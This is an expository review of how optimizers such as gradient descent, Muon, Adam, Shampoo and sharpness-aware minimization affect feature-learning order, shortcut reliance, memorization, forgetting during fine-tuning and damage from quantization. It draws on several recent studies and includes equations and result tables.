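Halfway through training, gradient descent has produced a network that is nearly rank one and captures almost nothing beyond the main pattern. The network produced by spectral descent uses both directions equally, even though one is four times as strong in the data.

Both rules end at strengths 4 and 1, because this task has only one solution. In *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace*, Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) therefore treat such differences in order as temporary. They also point out that a rule that learns weak patterns early does not necessarily retain noise. If a direction has strength zero in the data but not in the starting weights, ideal Muon removes it in finite time, while gradient descent only shrinks it slowly.

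The order in which features are learned can still affect the final network if training stops early or if several solutions fit the data perfectly. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues analyzed early stopping for a linear classifier whose classes have unequal frequencies, so rare classes correspond to weak directions. Under their assumptions, spectral descent's advantage over gradient descent on the rarest class grows at least linearly with time until spectral descent has fitted that class, and gradient descent later catches up.

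### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether the findings from the linear case also hold for a small convolutional network trained with full Muon. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify it. One test set contained digits without the pixel. In another, the pixel was misaligned, so that an image of a 7 had the pixel for 6. The researchers scored the misaligned images twice, once with the digit shown as the right answer and once with the digit indicated by the pixel.

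SGD's network relied on the shape for much longer than Muon's. Its best accuracy on digits without the pixel was higher, and Muon's network already depended noticeably on the pixel when its own accuracy on this set peaked. At the end of training, SGD's answers on misaligned images matched the digit more often than the pixel, while Muon's matched the pixel more often. SGD's preference remained stable when training was extended from 10 to 100 epochs. A linear classifier trained on the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel from either network, so both networks contained both features but differed in which one they used.

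The result depended on how bright the pixel was. SGD had the best peak accuracy on plain digits when the pixel was faint, but fell behind Muon as the pixel became brighter. The same switch occurred on misaligned images when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. The researchers attribute the switch to SGD learning the strongest feature first. They argue that this protects the network while the pixel is faint, because the shape is then the stronger feature, but makes SGD learn the shortcut first when the pixel is bright.

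The linear model explains this switch but not Muon's final preference for the pixel, since both rules end at the same strengths in that model. Peak accuracy also overstates the accuracy achievable in practice, because stopping at the peak requires images without the shortcut, and someone who doesn't know about the shortcut won't have them.

### Shared rules and memorized cases

Many different functions fit the data perfectly in the routing task of Dragutinović and colleagues, so the order of learning can affect which one the network ends up with. The task is a toy version of a system that handles text, images and sound. A linear network receives a number from 1 to 4 through one of seven input domains and produces an output in one of seven output domains. Each input domain represents the four numbers with its own set of vectors, but the correct output for a number is always the same. Each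 input domain has its own encoder and each output domain has its own decoder, with one shared 64-by-64 matrix between them.

Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of input and output domains, two for each input domain. The network trained with SGD gave the right output for all 49 pairs, and its shared matrix had approximately rank 4, the dimension of the underlying task. The network trained with spectral descent fitted the 14 training pairs equally well, and both training losses converged fully, but it failed on the unseen pairs. Its shared matrix used many more directions, which suggests that the network had stored the pairs separately.

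If all domains use a common code, the gradients from all pairs add up in the same few directions. Under gradient descent, those directions grow exponentially faster than directions that serve a single pair, so they fit the data before the single-pair directions have grown. Spectral descent grows every direction at the same speed, so a common code has no speed advantage.

The team trained a two-layer transformer, with two attention heads per layer, on sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers by a fixed skip. A skip of 3, for example, gives 1, 4, 7, 2 and so on. They trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested on −2. The network trained with SGD predicted the unseen skip nearly as well as the trained skip of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on the unseen skip. The SGD network relied more on one head, and the Muon network used both more equally. This agrees with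 a theorem in the same paper about simplified attention, in which gradient descent learns one head at a time and spectral descent learns all of them together.

Muon also failed when the researchers held out a different skip or used three or four heads. Adam and AdamW failed on the original task too. But SGD's success disappeared when the researchers replaced the squared error with the cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added feed-forward layers, all of which are standard in language models. It also disappeared when they reduced the rank of the heads from 12 to 8 or 4. SGD learned the task only with a learning rate five times higher in the first layer than in the second. The experiment shows that the choice of optimizer can determine whether a transformer finds a shared rule, but it is weak evidence about transformers as people normally build them.

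### Adam and the features that SGD misses

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) took a less favorable view of simplicity bias in *The Rich and the Simple*. Their theory uses points in a plane, where one class forms a cluster to the left of the origin and the other forms two clusters to the right, one high and one low. The horizontal coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. They proved that gradient descent on a two-layer ReLU network turns all hidden units toward the horizontal axis and produces a straight boundary. Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam, turns some units toward the diagonals, as in the two-weight example, and produces a bent boundary.

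The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss and fixed output weights. In experiments with finite data and the usual logistic loss, Adam's boundary was still closer to the best one, but its accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher. The gaps were much larger on some datasets with spurious features.

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch, accuracy after swapping the colors | 66.6% | 86% |
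| Dominoes, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 72.0 ± 0.9% | 73.4 ± 2.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 67.6 ± 3.1% | 68.2 ± 2.7% |
| MultiNLI, worst group | 54.4 ± 1.6% | 67.2 ± 1.9% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 43.7 ± 4.2% | 69.6 ± 2.2% |

In the first task, zeros had a red patch in the corner during training, and ones and twos had a green patch. Each Dominoes image shows a digit above a car or truck. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% of the training images. A network's worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature on which it is least accurate. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data tests whether the earlier layers represent the vehicle even if the original network ignored it. By this test, the network trained with SGD had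 learned a good deal about vehicles, and the one trained with Adam had learned more.

The last four rows are standard benchmarks on which the researchers fine-tuned pretrained networks. The spurious features are the background behind a bird, a celebrity's gender in a task about hair color, negation words in a task about whether sentences contradict each other, and mentions of demographic groups in a task about toxic comments. The gaps are within the error bars on the two image benchmarks. They are large on the two text benchmarks, but the optimizers were not compared on equal terms. On CivilComments, average accuracy was 73.0% with SGD and 83.7% with Adam, so part of the gap in the worst group is due to the SGD network having learned the whole task less well. The researchers also tried two learning rates for Adam on each benchmark and only one for SGD.

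A synthetic task in the same paper comes closer to a matched comparison. The label depends on eight of fifty binary inputs through a complicated rule, and one further input agrees with the label 90% of the time. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 97.9% for Adam and 89.6% for SGD. With a different distribution of starting weights, the figures were 97.3% and 95.6%, so the gap depended heavily on the starting weights. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues add that simplicity bias can be useful when new data resemble the training data.

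### Rare classes and rare facts

Muon has a similar advantage when the information that matters is uncommon. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues trained networks on colored digits in which each digit had its usual color 99% of the time. Muon was more accurate than two rules with other norms on digits in the unusual color, especially early in training. They also found that the strongest directions of variation in the images encoded color, and shape appeared only in weaker ones. In a photograph dataset where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, all the rules did about equally well on common classes, and Muon did better on rare ones.

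Muon did less well against Adam. Adam eventually matched Muon on Dominoes, was comparable on CelebA given enough fine-tuning, and did better on MultiNLI. But when the same team trained small transformers on simple stories, Muon learned both rare and frequent words faster than Adam.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people and then asked it questions about them. A few people appeared very often in the training text and most appeared rarely. Models trained with Muon, Adam and SGD all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the frequent people. On the rare ones, the Muon model learned faster and more evenly than the Adam model, and the SGD model did worst. The models were compared after equal amounts of training, so the Adam model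 might have caught up later.

Their explanation treats a weight matrix as a memory. If a vector $k_i$ stands for a question and $v_i$ for its answer, the matrix $W=\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ returns the right answer to each question, provided the $k_i$ are orthogonal and have length one. Each fact contributes one term to the gradient. The size of the term depends on how often the fact occurs, and Muon evens out these sizes.

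Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for a single training step large enough to raise the best-learned fact's probability to $1-\epsilon$. After that step, the worst-learned fact has almost the same probability with Muon, but with gradient descent its probability tends to zero as the number of facts $K$ grows. If a fifth of the facts make up four fifths of the data, the upper bound on this probability shrinks in proportion to $K^{-15/16}$. Sign descent can behave either way, depending on whether the vectors for different facts have non-zero entries in the same positions.

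To see where Muon's benefit arises in a transformer, the team applied it to some matrices and Adam to the rest. After 10,000 steps on ordinary web text, the validation loss was:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key | 3.89 |
| Value and output | 3.76 |
| Value, output and feed-forward | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Earlier research had found that transformers store facts in the value, output and feed-forward matrices. The query and key matrices have as many parameters as the value and output matrices, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference. The pattern supports the memory explanation, although the Muon models' low loss also means they had learned more overall by step 10,000.

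### Why the results are compatible

Gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones, which helps on some tasks and hurts on others. In the routing task, the strongest pattern is the rule that all domains share, so a network that learns it first will generalize. In the colored digits, the strongest pattern is the color, which is the wrong one to learn. In the biographies, no general rule lets a network infer a rarely mentioned person's birthday from a famous person's, so it has to memorize each fact, and a method that favors frequent facts wastes time.

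The pixel experiment is the best evidence for this explanation, because the researchers changed only the brightness of the spurious feature, and that changed which optimizer did better. The result may also explain why Adam beat SGD on digits with a patch of four colored pixels but lost to it on digits with one faint pixel. The patch is probably the stronger signal, though nobody has measured the two on the same scale.

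Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues measured which feature was dominant in the colored digits, but for most other datasets the explanation is still a hypothesis. For bird photographs or online comments, researchers usually infer that the spurious feature is simpler from networks' reliance on it, so using simplicity to explain that reliance would be circular. Dragutinović and colleagues likewise could not measure a feature's strength directly in a nonlinear network, and inferred it from the network's answers on misaligned images.

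### Batch noise and larger models

The theorems about spectral descent assume that every step uses the whole dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the noise from small batches restores much of gradient descent's ordering. At the start of training, the remaining gaps for the two directions of strength 4 and 1 are about 4 and 1. Without noise, both gaps have the sign $+1$, so both directions grow at full speed. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each gap before taking its sign often makes the sign wrong. The sign then averages 0.31 for the strong direction and 0.08 for the weak one, so the average step is again nearly proportional to the gap.

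In Jacobs and Burkholz's noisy two-layer model, a direction's learned strength $\sigma$ approaches its target $s$ at a rate proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma}\,(s-\sigma)$, after time is rescaled. Starting from near zero, a direction of strength 4 is therefore learned in half the time of a direction of strength 1, whereas under noiseless spectral descent it would take twice as long. The separation is milder than under gradient descent, but it increases with depth. Jacobs and Burkholz also found that smaller batches gave Muon-trained vision transformers and language models a lower effective rank, which roughly counts the directions a matrix uses. *The Rich and the Simple* reports a related effect for Adam, whose boundary was less bent when trained with batches of 50 examples than with the full dataset, though still more bent than SGD's.

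Noise does not always restore the order of learning. The two optimizers still behaved differently when Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 in the pixel experiment and 14 in the routing task. The noise in the theory is also equally strong in all directions, unlike real batch noise. A Muon-trained network's simplicity bias may therefore depend on the batch size and the task as well as the update rule.

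The evidence on large models is thin. Each experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues took minutes on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison of matrices in a model with 700 million parameters and found a similar pattern, but that result concerns the loss, not shortcuts or shared rules. Dragutinović and colleagues also cite Liu, Wang and Zhang, who found that GPT-2 memorized more with Muon than with Adam or SGD, which is relevant to Muon's weaker results after fine-tuning on reasoning. Testing SGD's simplicity bias directly in a large language model is difficult because researchers don't yet know how to train such models stably with SGD. The realistic choice at that scale is between Adam and Muon, and neither learned the unseen skip in the small transformer.

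## Why some networks keep their abilities through further training and compression

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained language model on new examples before anyone uses it, and many also quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Both steps alter the weights and tend to damage abilities the model already had. The damage can differ greatly between two models with the same pretraining loss. To explain this difference, researchers have mostly studied the curvature of the loss around the pretrained weights and whether the fine-tuning optimizer matches the pretraining one.

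### Forgetting as distance and curvature

Let $L$ be the pretraining loss, $\theta$ the pretrained weights and $\Delta$ the change that a later step makes to them. If the change is small,

$$L(\theta+\Delta)\approx L(\theta)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. After long pretraining the gradient is close to zero, so the middle term nearly vanishes. The rise in the old loss is then approximately

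$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta^\top H\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature in the direction of the change. A move of length 0.1 costs $\tfrac12\times0.01\times10=0.05$ if the curvature is 10, and only 0.01 if the curvature is 2. Doubling the distance quadruples the cost, while doubling the curvature doubles it.

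Curvature differs between directions. If it is 10 along one weight and 2 along another, it is 6 in the direction that changes both equally, and a move of length 0.1 in that direction raises the loss by 0.03. The largest eigenvalue of $H$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, where a move of a given length raises the loss most. In a random direction, the expected curvature is the average of all the eigenvalues. Fine-tuning moves the weights in a direction that is neither the steepest nor random, so neither number determines how much a model forgets.

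Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) use this approximation in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* to argue for flatter pretrained models. They point out that a pretraining team can't target the relevant direction because it doesn't yet know the fine-tuning task. The approximation fails if fine-tuning moves the weights so far that the curvature changes. The approximation also applies to quantization, where $\Delta$ is the rounding errors. These errors can be large with four bits, which allow only 16 different values.

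### How sharpness-aware minimization works

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has a low loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

The radius $\rho$ sets the size of the neighborhood. Finding the worst point exactly would take too long, so each training step approximates it:

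1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta+\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
3. Compute a second gradient at this point.
4. Return to $\theta$ and step against the second gradient.

The second gradient is approximately $g+\rho\,Hg/\lVert g\rVert$, so it contains information about curvature that the first one lacks. For example, suppose a model with weights $a$ and $b$ predicts $abx$ for an input $x$, and its loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair with $ab=1$ fits perfectly and computes the same function, but the largest curvature at such a pair is $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 at $(1,1)$ and about 9.1 at $(3,\tfrac13)$.

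Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so its starting point determines which fit it reaches. Even near a perfect fit, SAM keeps shrinking both weights slightly, and reducing the loss then brings $ab$ back to 1. Together, these changes slowly move the weights toward $(1,1)$, the flattest fit.

In large networks, the batch size affects which kind of curvature SAM reduces. Theory suggests that SAM reduces the average curvature when it uses one example per step, and the maximum curvature when it uses the whole dataset. SAM computes a second gradient at each step, which roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

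### Why the learning rate limits sharpness

Ordinary gradient descent controls curvature too, through its learning rate $\eta$. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, the loss is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ and its gradient is $\lambda w$, so one step gives

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)\,w_t.$$

With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1 and a curvature $\lambda$ of 19, each step multiplies the weight $w$ by −0.9, so the weight alternates in sign and shrinks toward zero. With a curvature of 21, the factor is −1.1, so the weight alternates in sign and grows. The boundary is at $\lambda=2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

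On an exactly quadratic loss, training diverges when the largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks using the whole dataset at every step and found that the largest curvature rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over long ones. When they lowered the learning rate, the curvature immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit.

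Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the weights are displaced by $x$ along the direction of highest curvature, $\lambda$. The gradient then contains a term proportional to $x$, which mostly cancels out over time because $x$ changes sign as the weights jump from side to side. It also contains $\tfrac12x^2\nabla\lambda$, which keeps its sign because $x$ is squared. Stepping against this term lowers the curvature. Once the curvature is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the jumps shrink. A higher learning rate lowers this threshold and so leads to a flatter network.

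Adam has a similar limit on the curvature after preconditioning, but Muon seems able to exceed it. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on part of CIFAR-10 and found that Muon stayed well above the corresponding limit without diverging. They suspect that Muon's steps align poorly with the directions of highest preconditioned curvature, but did not test this. A high learning rate may therefore be a weaker guide to sharpness in a network trained with Muon.

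### Pretraining for flatness

Watts and colleagues pretrained models with 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, using the architecture of OLMo, a family of open language models. They compared AdamW with a version of SAM that applies AdamW's rule to the second gradient. Both optimizers used the learning rate that gave AdamW the lowest pretraining loss, a choice that favored AdamW.

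They then fine-tuned each model on five datasets of code, mathematics, instructions and music, using many learning rates. A model can avoid forgetting by learning almost nothing, so the team compared runs that reached the same loss on the new task. The biggest difference they highlight was in the 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens. Fine-tuning on StarCoder, a code dataset, raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 with AdamW pretraining and 0.1 with SAM, an 80% reduction in forgetting. The benefit was smallest on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that probably resembles the pretraining text more closely.

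Watts and colleagues found that SAM models forgot less than AdamW models even when both had the same pretraining loss. They controlled for loss because the SAM models often had a slightly higher one, and Springer and colleagues had found in 2025 that very long pretraining can make models easier to damage. SAM might therefore have helped only by slowing training down. On three of the five datasets, as pretraining continued past a loss of about 3.43, AdamW models performed worse after fine-tuning, while SAM models kept improving.

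The effects of the learning rate were consistent with the $2/\eta$ limit, although the limit strictly concerns gradient descent on the whole dataset. A moderate peak learning rate gave the lowest pretraining loss, but higher rates led to less forgetting. They also reduced the damage from quantization, even at ten times the rate that was best for pretraining loss. Lowering the learning rate over the final 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss, while doing so over the final 5%, the shortest period tried, gave the least forgetting. A long phase at low learning rates may give the curvature more time to rise. Choosing either setting by pretraining loss would therefore have produced a model that forgets more.

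SAM also reduced the damage from four-bit quantization. After 24 billion tokens of pretraining, quantization raised the loss of the 60-million-parameter model by 0.14 when it was trained with AdamW and by 0.08 when it was trained with SAM. With the largest amounts of pretraining, SAM cut the damage to between a half and a third of what it was with AdamW. Adding random noise to the weights, which is related to what evolution strategies do, gave a similar ranking.

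To avoid doubling the compute for all of pretraining, the team then used SAM only in the final phase. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it on another 50 billion with either AdamW or SAM. The two models scored 43.2 and 42.9 on average across ten benchmarks. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, the drop in the benchmark average was 31% smaller for the SAM model. The drop was 22% smaller after fine-tuning on a second mathematics dataset and 35% smaller after Tülu-3, but SAM did not help on the music dataset.

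Quantizing these two models to four bits lowered the averages to 38.9 for AdamW and 40.6 for SAM. Measured from AdamW's starting score, SAM lost 40% less. About four fifths of this advantage came from GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, where AdamW's score fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and SAM's from 42.5 to 35.2. On the other nine benchmarks, SAM lost about 17% less. The 40% figure therefore makes the large-scale result for quantization look more general than it is.

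Watts and colleagues also tested whether curvature explains the benefit. For 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on StarCoder, they measured curvature along the change in the weights. It rose with the amount of pretraining, but more slowly with SAM, and it fell as the peak learning rate increased. The approximation $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ usually overestimated forgetting. It was accurate for small fine-tuning learning rates and short pretraining, but much too high for AdamW models with long pretraining, where SAM's advantage was largest. Curvature is therefore better at predicting which models forget less than at predicting the size of the difference. SAM and higher peak learning rates both lowered curvature and reduced forgetting, which makes a causal role more plausible than evidence from SAM alone would. The team tested only supervised fine-tuning and quantization, so it is unknown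 whether the benefit extends to reinforcement learning.

### Fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer

Forgetting also depends on the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights, which the optimizer influences. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 small, an early language model, once with AdamW and once with Muon. They fine-tuned both versions with each optimizer on instructions, mathematics and code, and compared forgetting at equal performance on the new task. Reusing the pretraining optimizer caused the least forgetting in every case. Models fine-tuned with SGD also learned the new tasks, but with much more forgetting.

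Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta had pretrained with AdamW, again caused less forgetting with AdamW than with Muon. The researchers had no comparable model pretrained with Muon, so this larger test covers only half of the claim.

Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found the same pattern in two models with 561 million parameters, one pretrained with Muon and the other with Adam. Fine-tuning the Muon-pretrained model reduced its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new text to 71.6% of its earlier value with Muon and 73.9% with Adam. For the Adam-pretrained model, perplexity fell to 71.9% with Muon and 71.0% with Adam. Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics, reached 57.4% accuracy on the new task with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. Its average accuracy on five commonsense benchmarks fell from 63.5% to 55.4% with Muon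 and 56.8% with Adam. The model fine-tuned with Muon learned less and forgot more, so stronger learning can't explain its greater forgetting.

Qu and colleagues found that LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additional matrices, reduces the harm from a mismatched optimizer. Liu and colleagues found that for every LoRA model, some fully fine-tuned model had learned at least as much and forgotten less. These results are compatible because Liu and colleagues included models with low learning rates and models from partway through fine-tuning, while Qu and colleagues mostly compared methods at the learning rate that was best for the new task. At such rates full fine-tuning changes the weights more, so limiting the change with LoRA helps more.

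### Why a matching optimizer may help

Liu and colleagues looked for properties of the pretrained models that could explain the effect. The average stable rank of the weight matrices was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon, so Muon's matrices used more directions in earnest. This is plausible because each Muon step has nearly equal strength in all directions. The activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers, also differed. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, the team measured

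$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The ratio is 1 if all entries are equally large and $1/\sqrt d$ if only one is non-zero. It was lower with AdamW, especially for the inputs to each layer, so fewer entries carried most of the activity.

Their explanation uses the norms behind the optimizers. A layer computes $y=Wx$, and for suitable norms

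$$\lVert Wx\rVert_\beta\le\lVert W\rVert_{\alpha,\beta}\,\lVert x\rVert_\alpha.$$

In this notation, Muon's norm has $\alpha=\beta=2$, while sign descent's norm, and roughly Adam's, has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=\infty$. Liu and colleagues argue that an optimizer therefore tends to keep $\lVert x\rVert_\alpha$ small, and that a small $\lVert x\rVert_1$ favors sparse activations. The inequality alone doesn't prove this, because it limits the output without forcing training to shrink the input. But they also built two optimizers from other norms and found consistently sparser inputs when $\alpha$ was 1.

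To connect activations to forgetting, they approximate the Hessian of a layer by the average of $xx^\top$ over the pretraining data. For a change $\Delta W$ in the layer's weights, this gives

$$\text{forgetting}\ \propto\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert\Delta W\,x\rVert_2^2.$$

Fine-tuning does little harm if the new weights barely change a layer's outputs on old inputs. Compare a sparse input $(1,0,0,0)$ with a dense input $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, both of Euclidean length 1. If sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, changes every weight by 0.01, one output can change by 0.01 on the sparse input and by 0.02 on the dense one. With 768 entries, the change on the dense input can be about 28 times as large. A Muon step has the same upper limit on both inputs, because that limit depends only on their Euclidean length. Fine-tuning with Adam is therefore risky for a model whose activations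 are dense, as they are after pretraining with Muon.

When a model's activations are sparse, Muon restricts updates more than necessary, because it limits the combined effect of many active inputs even though few are active at once. The model therefore learns less of the new task for the same amount of forgetting. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this result, but they assume that activations follow the optimizer's norm almost perfectly and that Adam behaves like sign descent. The theorem supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for the results in real models.

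The GPT-2 model pretrained with Muon kept only some of its advantages over the one pretrained with AdamW when each was fine-tuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain it. Before fine-tuning, the Muon model had a lower loss on all three new tasks, including 3.20 against 3.51 on mathematics. After fine-tuning, its balance of learning and forgetting was clearly better on instructions, slightly better on code, and slightly worse on mathematics.

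Liu and colleagues suspect that models trained with Muon memorize examples before learning their patterns, which would hurt most on small datasets. They trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its words shuffled, which a model can only memorize. The table shows how often each model reproduced the next eight tokens exactly.

| Optimizer | Ordinary text | Shuffled text | Training loss |
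|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

Muon's lower training loss partly explains its higher score on shuffled text, but not its lower score on ordinary text. The result fits the earlier finding that Muon learns strong and weak patterns at more equal speeds. It is only indirect evidence about reasoning, because Liu and colleagues measured the GPT-2 models' loss on written mathematics solutions, not whether the models solved problems.

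### Shampoo and the number of dimensions in use

Pascanu and colleagues argue that non-diagonal preconditioners reduce forgetting for a different reason. The gradient estimates the effect of each weight separately, so gradient descent can change several weights to correct the same error and overshoot. They think this unnecessary movement spreads a network's internal representation over more dimensions than the task needs, which leaves less room for later tasks. Shampoo's non-diagonal preconditioner should reduce this movement.

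In one experiment, small networks learned three versions of MNIST one after another, each with the pixels in a different fixed order. SGD, AdamW and Shampoo were tuned separately, and training on each version stopped when its test error was lowest. From the same starting weights, Shampoo had the best average accuracy over all three versions at the end. In a network with 100 hidden units, the activations also varied along fewer dimensions after training with Shampoo.

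In another experiment, a network learned to recognize the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair. With Shampoo, it forgot less, and its representations of different digits overlapped less. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference. The experiments show that the optimizer can affect forgetting in small networks, but they don't isolate wasted movement as the cause, because none of them changed the number of dimensions while keeping the optimizer fixed.

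Muon, a relative of Shampoo, leaves weight matrices with a higher stable rank, which is compatible with Shampoo's lower-dimensional representations. Liu and colleagues measured the rank of weights, while Pascanu and colleagues measured the dimensions of activations. A 100-by-100 identity matrix has a stable rank of 100, yet if its inputs vary along only three dimensions, so do its outputs. Muon's dense activations don't conflict with the Shampoo result either, because dense vectors can span few dimensions. For example, all multiples of $(1,1,1,1)$ lie on a single line. Since the studies also used different optimizers and networks, it is still unclear whether Muon reduces the number of dimensions that activations use.

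### Quantization damage after different optimizers

The choice of optimizer can greatly affect how much accuracy a model loses when quantized, even between models with equal loss. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes to the same validation loss with different optimizers. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to four bits. The table gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks after rounding. Accuracy before rounding was very similar across optimizers at each size.

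| Optimizer | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 760 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.2% | 49.2% | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Muon | 45.2% | 47.4% | 50.0% | 47.8% |
| Shampoo | 45.7% | 53.9% | 59.3% | 63.9% |

Across the 760-million-parameter models, two common measures of outliers, activations much larger than the rest, had little or no correlation with accuracy after quantization. Models trained with Muon had the smallest outliers but lost a lot of accuracy, while those trained with Shampoo had the largest and lost the least. Engineers often blame outliers for quantization damage because a few very large values make the rounding intervals wide, so rounding represents all the smaller values poorly.

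Vlassis and colleagues instead followed the error through the network. If $h_\ell$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$ in the original model and $h_\ell^{q}$ is the same vector after quantization, the relative error is

$$R_\ell=\frac{\lVert h_\ell^{q}-h_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

The total quantization error at layer $\ell$, $R_\ell$, splits exactly into the error from earlier layers, the error the layer adds, and an interaction between the two. It correlated strongly with accuracy because it includes how later layers amplify or reduce earlier errors. Outlier measures are computed one layer at a time, so they leave this out. However, computing $R_\ell$ requires quantizing the model first, so it describes the damage more than it explains why models trained with Muon are vulnerable.

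Muon's weakness does not appear in every test. In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) continued training GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, then rounded only the weights to four bits. Perplexity on GPT-2 rose by 4.0% after Muon and 3.6% after AdamW. On Pythia, it rose by 11.0% after Muon and 11.1% after AdamW. The gap between the optimizers may be smaller here because the activations were not quantized, the models were small, or the training was short, since both models started from existing pretrained weights.

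Changes to the architecture can also help. The review *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, which combines Muon with changes to the normalization and embedding layers. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens withstood four-bit quantization much better than a comparison model trained with Adam. This shows that training with Muon need not produce a fragile model, but not how much of the improvement came from Muon.

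### Sharpness-aware versions of Muon

*Sharpness-Aware Muon* (2026) points out that Muon's update rule does not explicitly reduce sharpness. Several groups have therefore combined Muon with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) replaces SAM's uphill step with one that, like Muon's own step, has nearly equal singular values. Combining this new uphill step with Muon gave the best validation accuracy on two image classifiers. It helped least when the final update used ordinary gradient descent, so the uphill step and the final update seem to work best when they use the same norm.

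Geetika and colleagues designed SOMA to avoid computing a second gradient. It builds the uphill move from the previous step's gradient and Muon's running average, and it added about 3% to the training time of GPT-2. On Pythia, quantization raised perplexity by 11.0% without SOMA, 10.6% with it, and 10.2% with a slower version that computes a fresh gradient. On GPT-2, perplexity after quantization was almost the same with every variant of Muon.

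Their results on forgetting were also modest. The slower version reduced average forgetting by 16% on GPT-2, with almost all of the reduction on code, and none of the variants helped much on Pythia. Fine-tuning with Muon caused 1.6 times as much forgetting as AdamW on GPT-2 and 2.1 times as much on Pythia. They attribute part of this difference to a mismatch with AdamW pretraining, but the cause is uncertain because they describe a single starting model for all optimizers, while their tables list a different starting loss for each.

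These gains are much smaller than those of Watts and colleagues. This may be partly because Geetika and colleagues continued pretraining for only about 400 million tokens, and SAM's advantage over AdamW grew with longer pretraining.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its function. In the example with the product $ab$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(3,\tfrac13)$ give the same function but different sharpness. If performance on new data depends only on the function, raw sharpness alone cannot explain that performance.

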